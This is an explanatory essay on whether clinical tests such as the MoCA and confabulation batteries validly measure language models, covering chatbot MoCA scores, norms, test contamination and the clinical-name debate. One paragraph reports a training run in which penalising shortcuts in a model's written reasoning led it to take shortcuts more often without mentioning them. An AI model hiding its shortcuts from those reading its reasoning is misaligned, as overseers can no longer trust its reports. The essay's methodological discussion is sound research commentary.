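The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) is a ten-minute test, scored out of 30, that doctors use to screen for mild cognitive impairment. *Screening for Mild Cognitive Impairment in the Preoperative Setting* describes a validation study that compared MoCA scores with diagnoses from a memory clinic. At a cut-off of 25 or below, the test correctly identified 90% of the impaired people (its sensitivity) and 87% of the unimpaired people (its specificity). Studies of other groups found that the best cut-off was 24 or below, or 21 or below, so a cut-off that works in one population may not work in another.

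In *The Montreal cognitive assessment (MoCA) 8.1 version, including the memory index score*, Dapor, Devita and colleagues (2025) collected norms for the latest version from 668 healthy Italians aged 18 to 99. They examined how age, education and sex affect the score, so that a clinician can compare a patient with similar people. The MoCA also agrees well with an older dementia test, the Mini-Mental State Examination. *Feasibility study of the effects of art as a creative engagement intervention* cites a correlation of .87 between the two tests and .92 between repeated sittings of the MoCA. People can improve with practice, so the neurologist in *Dynamics of Cognitive Function in Patients with Heart Failure* used different versions of the test at the first visit and the follow-up.

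Even with all this evidence, a low score is not a diagnosis. If a share *b* of the people tested are impaired, the probability that someone with a low score is impaired is

sensitivity × *b* / [sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)].

In a memory clinic where half the patients are impaired, the probability that a patient who tests positive is impaired is .45/(.45 + .065), or 87%. In a group where only a tenth are impaired, it is .09/(.09 + .117), or 43%. Nobody can do this calculation for chatbots, because no one has diagnosed them by some other method and counted how many are impaired.

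### Three tests of confabulation that disagree

Tests of confabulation have much weaker support. Heirene and colleagues report how three of them compare in patients with Korsakoff's syndrome: carers' ratings on the Nijmegen–Venray list, the 64-question version of the Confabulation Battery, and the Provoked Confabulation Test.

| Tests compared | Correlation between confabulation scores |
|---|---|
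| Nijmegen–Venray list (total score) and Provoked Confabulation Test | .51 |
| Nijmegen–Venray list (total score) and Confabulation Battery | .17 |
| Confabulation Battery and Provoked Confabulation Test | .11 |

Only the first correlation was statistically significant. With fewer than thirty patients, the true value of either of the others could be as high as about .5, still far below the .87 for the two dementia tests. A patient who confabulates a lot on one of these tests may therefore confabulate very little on another.

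The tests also differed in how well they separated the Korsakoff patients from people with milder alcohol-related impairment. The groups were about one standard deviation apart on the carers' list, although the carers knew the diagnoses. The Provoked Confabulation Test did not separate them. Only one of nine scores from the Battery did, the score for answering "I don't know" to unanswerable questions about the past. Nine independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about 37% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the unanswerable questions separate the groups.

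Only the carers' list correlated with tests of memory. This would be expected if confabulation comes from a memory disorder, but it could also mean that the list partly measures memory. None of the three correlated significantly with tests of executive function (planning and control), which does not fit well with the theory that frontal damage turns amnesia into confabulation.

Tests of language models can disagree in the same way. Wang and colleagues measured whether models could spot a false scientific answer, either by judging one answer at a time or by comparing a true answer with a false one. Gemma 3 27B did better than the smaller Gemma 3 12B on single answers (71% correct against 65%) but worse on pairs (56% against 71%).

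### Chatbots take the dementia test

The MoCA is better supported than the confabulation tests, so it shows more clearly what can go wrong when testers give a model the same clinical test they would give a patient. In *Age against the machine*, Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024) gave it to five chatbots, typing the instructions that patients normally hear.

| Chatbot | Drawing and trail making (5) | Delayed recall (5) | Orientation (6) | Other tasks (14) | Total (30) |
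|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 3 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 14 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 16 |

Scores of 26 and above count as normal, so Dayan and colleagues concluded that every chatbot except ChatGPT 4o showed signs of mild cognitive impairment. If only scores of 24 and below had counted as impaired, ChatGPT 4 and Claude would have passed too.

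Claude and ChatGPT 4 also failed only because of the questions about place. Each lost two points on them and would otherwise have scored 27. All five chatbots knew the date, but only Gemini 1.5 said where it was. Claude replied that the answer depended on the user's location. Dayan and colleagues compare this to the way patients with dementia turn a question back on the doctor, but a chatbot with no information about its location should say so.

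Other parts of the test also measure something different in a chatbot. In delayed recall, the five words normally remain in the chatbot's context window, so neither full marks nor the two zeros are evidence about memory or amnesia. In the trail-making task, which requires joining numbers and letters in order, Claude described the correct path in words but got no point because it could not draw it. ChatGPT 4o copied a cube correctly only after the researchers told it to draw it with typed characters.

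The paper appeared in the Christmas issue of the *BMJ*, a medical journal that publishes light-hearted research at that time of year. Dayan and colleagues say they used the clinical terms only as metaphors. But Language Log's *Age against the machine* (2025) points out that several news outlets reported the findings without irony. *DiAbot*, a paper about a chatbot that screens for dementia, also cites the scores as evidence of visuospatial deficits.

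Several critics objected to the claim that "older" chatbots had declined like older patients. Readers of Language Log pointed out that an older chatbot is one that came out earlier and was worse from the start. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2025) quotes a letter from Aaron Sterling, who runs a medical data company, and Roxana Daneshjou of Stanford, who thought testing models after significant updates would be more instructive. Dayan replied that many critics had taken the framing too literally, but that the study had a serious purpose.

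*Screening cognitive assessments (MMSE, CDT, MoCA) of eight large language models* repeated the exercise with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran each test three times. Sonnet 4.5 did best but still fell short of full marks on both the MoCA and the Mini-Mental State Examination. Clock drawing and trail making were the hardest tasks. In Kelly and colleagues' tests of late 2026, models still struggled with pictures. The chatbots of 2024 were weak at visual tasks, but this was not a sign of dementia.

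### Norms without a healthy population

There is no population of healthy language models to provide norms, so testers usually compare models with people. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with people on 51 tests of vision. Published norms existed for 24 of the tests, and the researchers recruited 60 people online to provide norms for the rest.

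Clinicians call a deficit clinically significant if the score is more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. If scores follow a bell curve, a healthy person would score that low on about one test in 50. GPT-4o and Claude each scored that low on 18 of the 50 tests with usable norms, and Gemini on 16. The models were slightly better than people at recognising objects but much worse at simpler tasks, such as comparing the sizes of circles.

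These norms show how the models differ from people, but not that anything is wrong with the models. Clinicians often lack a patient's earlier scores, so they use norms instead. A patient who does far worse than other people of his age and education has probably lost an ability he once had. We can't infer the same about a model that cannot compare two circles, because it may never have learned to.

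When a patient can name objects but not compare lines, clinicians infer from this dissociation that the two abilities are at least partly separate in the brain, because the damage removed one and spared the other. The same pattern in a model may instead reflect its training data, since captions often name the objects in a picture but seldom state which of two lines is longer. The pattern still shows that a tester cannot use a model's score for one ability to predict its score for the other.

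Using other models as the norm would hide any fault they all share. Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident, so a typical degree of overconfidence would count as normal. A tester can measure calibration without norms by comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy.

### Induced damage as a criterion

A brain scan can show a lesion regardless of what the patient says, so researchers can check a clinical test against scans rather than only against other tests. Deliberately damaging a model, as in the compression study by Izawa and colleagues, can serve the same purpose. The tester knows exactly what changed and can measure the model's abilities before and after, which a clinician can rarely do.

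This validates a test only as a detector of that damage. Most false answers come from undamaged models, and a test that reliably identifies compressed models might not help explain why an undamaged one invents a reference.

A better criterion for confabulation would be a record of what the model had the chance to learn. A researcher could invent a hundred people, train a model on the birthplaces of half of them, and then ask it where each of the hundred was born. The researcher would know which questions the model had any basis for answering, without relying on its answers or its confidence. But this requires access to the training process, so outside testers could not use this method with most commercial models.

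### Published items and coached answers

A patient might remember a few questions from an earlier visit, but a model may have been trained on the whole test, the scoring instructions and articles that discuss the answers. Dayan and colleagues found a sign of this when they showed Gemini a large letter H made of small S's. Gemini identified the picture as a Navon figure, psychologists' name for this kind of test image. The researchers note that familiarity with the test may call for different scoring.

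Testers can replace published items with new ones. In the study of vision, most of the pictures could not have been in the training data, because the researchers had generated them or scanned them from clinical tests that are not available online. But norms apply only to the items that people took, so testers who write new items need to collect new norms from people. Testers can also give a model old and new items of equal difficulty. A much higher score on the old items would suggest that the model had seen them.

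New questions do not help if training has changed how a model talks about itself. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) warns that a model can learn to write "I may be wrong" and still be poorly calibrated. It recommends varied, automatically generated scenarios instead of a fixed test that developers could train models to pass.

Training can also change the measure directly. Google reports in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that, during one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall did not mean that it took fewer shortcuts. A tester who read only the reasoning could have mistaken the change for a large improvement.

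Coaching affects patients too. In Triviño's study, the therapist discouraged guessing, so the rise in correct answers was better evidence that patients had improved than the drop in confabulations. People testing models likewise need a measure that the training did not target. When they test for shortcuts, that means checking what the model did as well as what it wrote.

### What counts as one subject

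Clinical norms describe how scores vary between people, and each patient counts as one subject. A model's answers vary across runs and prompts, so a tester has to decide what counts as one subject.

Suppose a tester asks a model unanswerable questions using four differently worded prompts, with 50 runs each, and the model abstains in 10%, 20%, 60% and 70% of the runs, an average of 40%. Treating all 200 runs as independent gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, while treating each prompt as one observation gives about 15. The larger figure is the right one for predicting what the model will do with other prompts, and more runs of the same four would hardly reduce it. Differences this large between prompts are realistic, given how much a single added instruction changed the results in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

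Conclusions about language models in general require testing many models, and even then the models are not fully independent of one another. In the study of vision, the three models' scores across the 51 tests correlated at more than .79, so testing all three provided less information than testing three unrelated systems would have.

For most purposes, the best unit to test is probably a specific version of a model with specific instructions, settings and tools, because that is what people use. Its score may no longer apply after an update. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin similarly propose profiles tied to one version and one field of use, with regular retesting.

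### The dispute over clinical names

Researchers also disagree about whether clinical names suit model errors. Wang and colleagues define confabulation as fabricated but coherent content that appears convincing, and say this follows clinical usage. Their definition omits the patient's belief in the story, which distinguishes confabulation from lying.

In *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV*, Borrill (2026) makes the strongest claim for a parallel between language models and Korsakoff's syndrome, calling the parallel formal and "not metaphorical". A language model produces tokens one at a time and cannot go back to change them. On Borrill's account, a Korsakoff patient likewise fills a gap in memory with a plausible story without checking it against what happened. The patient's conviction and the model's fluency make the result seem reliable, and an outsider has to discover the error.

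The resemblance is real but too general to support a diagnosis, because Borrill finds the same pattern in email and in cloud storage that overwrites one version of a file with another. His comparison also lists different root causes, brain damage in the patient and network design in the model. And although a model cannot change a token once it has produced it, many current models can draft an answer in their reasoning, check it and reject it. If producing text one token at a time were the main cause of these failures, models that all work this way should fail at similar rates. Yet Claude Mythos Preview invented things far less often than Claude Opus 4.6 when a request went beyond the model's capabilities.

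The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad also prefers "confabulation" to "hallucination", but he does not mean a memory disorder. In *On LLM "Hallucination" vs "Confabulation"* (2025), a conversation with Claude on his blog Skywritings, he compares model errors with Capgras syndrome, in which a patient believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, and Cotard syndrome, in which a patient may believe that he is dead. Claude suggested that these patients invent a story to make sense of a strange experience, much as a model produces coherent text. Harnad added that patients have feelings and models do not, and that no one knows the mechanism behind confabulation or anosognosia. If he is right that the mechanism is unknown, it is too early to claim that models share it.

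Claude's agreement adds little support, because it began with the memory-disorder definition and dropped it as soon as Harnad objected. Still, the comparison fits some errors well. When Lindsey made Claude Opus 4.1 accept the word "bread" as its own, the model had something odd to explain and made up reasons for having thought of the word. The comparison fits a wrong answer to a trivia question less well, because there is no strange experience to make sense of.

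Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin avoid the question of mechanism. In their view, a tester can measure a model's suggestibility or tendency to confabulate as long as its behaviour shows stable patterns under controlled conditions, even if the model has no human-like experiences. Such patterns are enough to predict behaviour. If a model accepts false corrections in 40% of varied tests, a user has reason to be careful, whatever the cause.

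A false answer is not enough to explain a model's behaviour. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin acknowledge that it may come from poor calibration, weak source monitoring or pressure to be helpful, among other causes. To attribute it to weak source monitoring, a tester would have to show that the model also fails other source-monitoring tests, even when it is under no pressure to be helpful.
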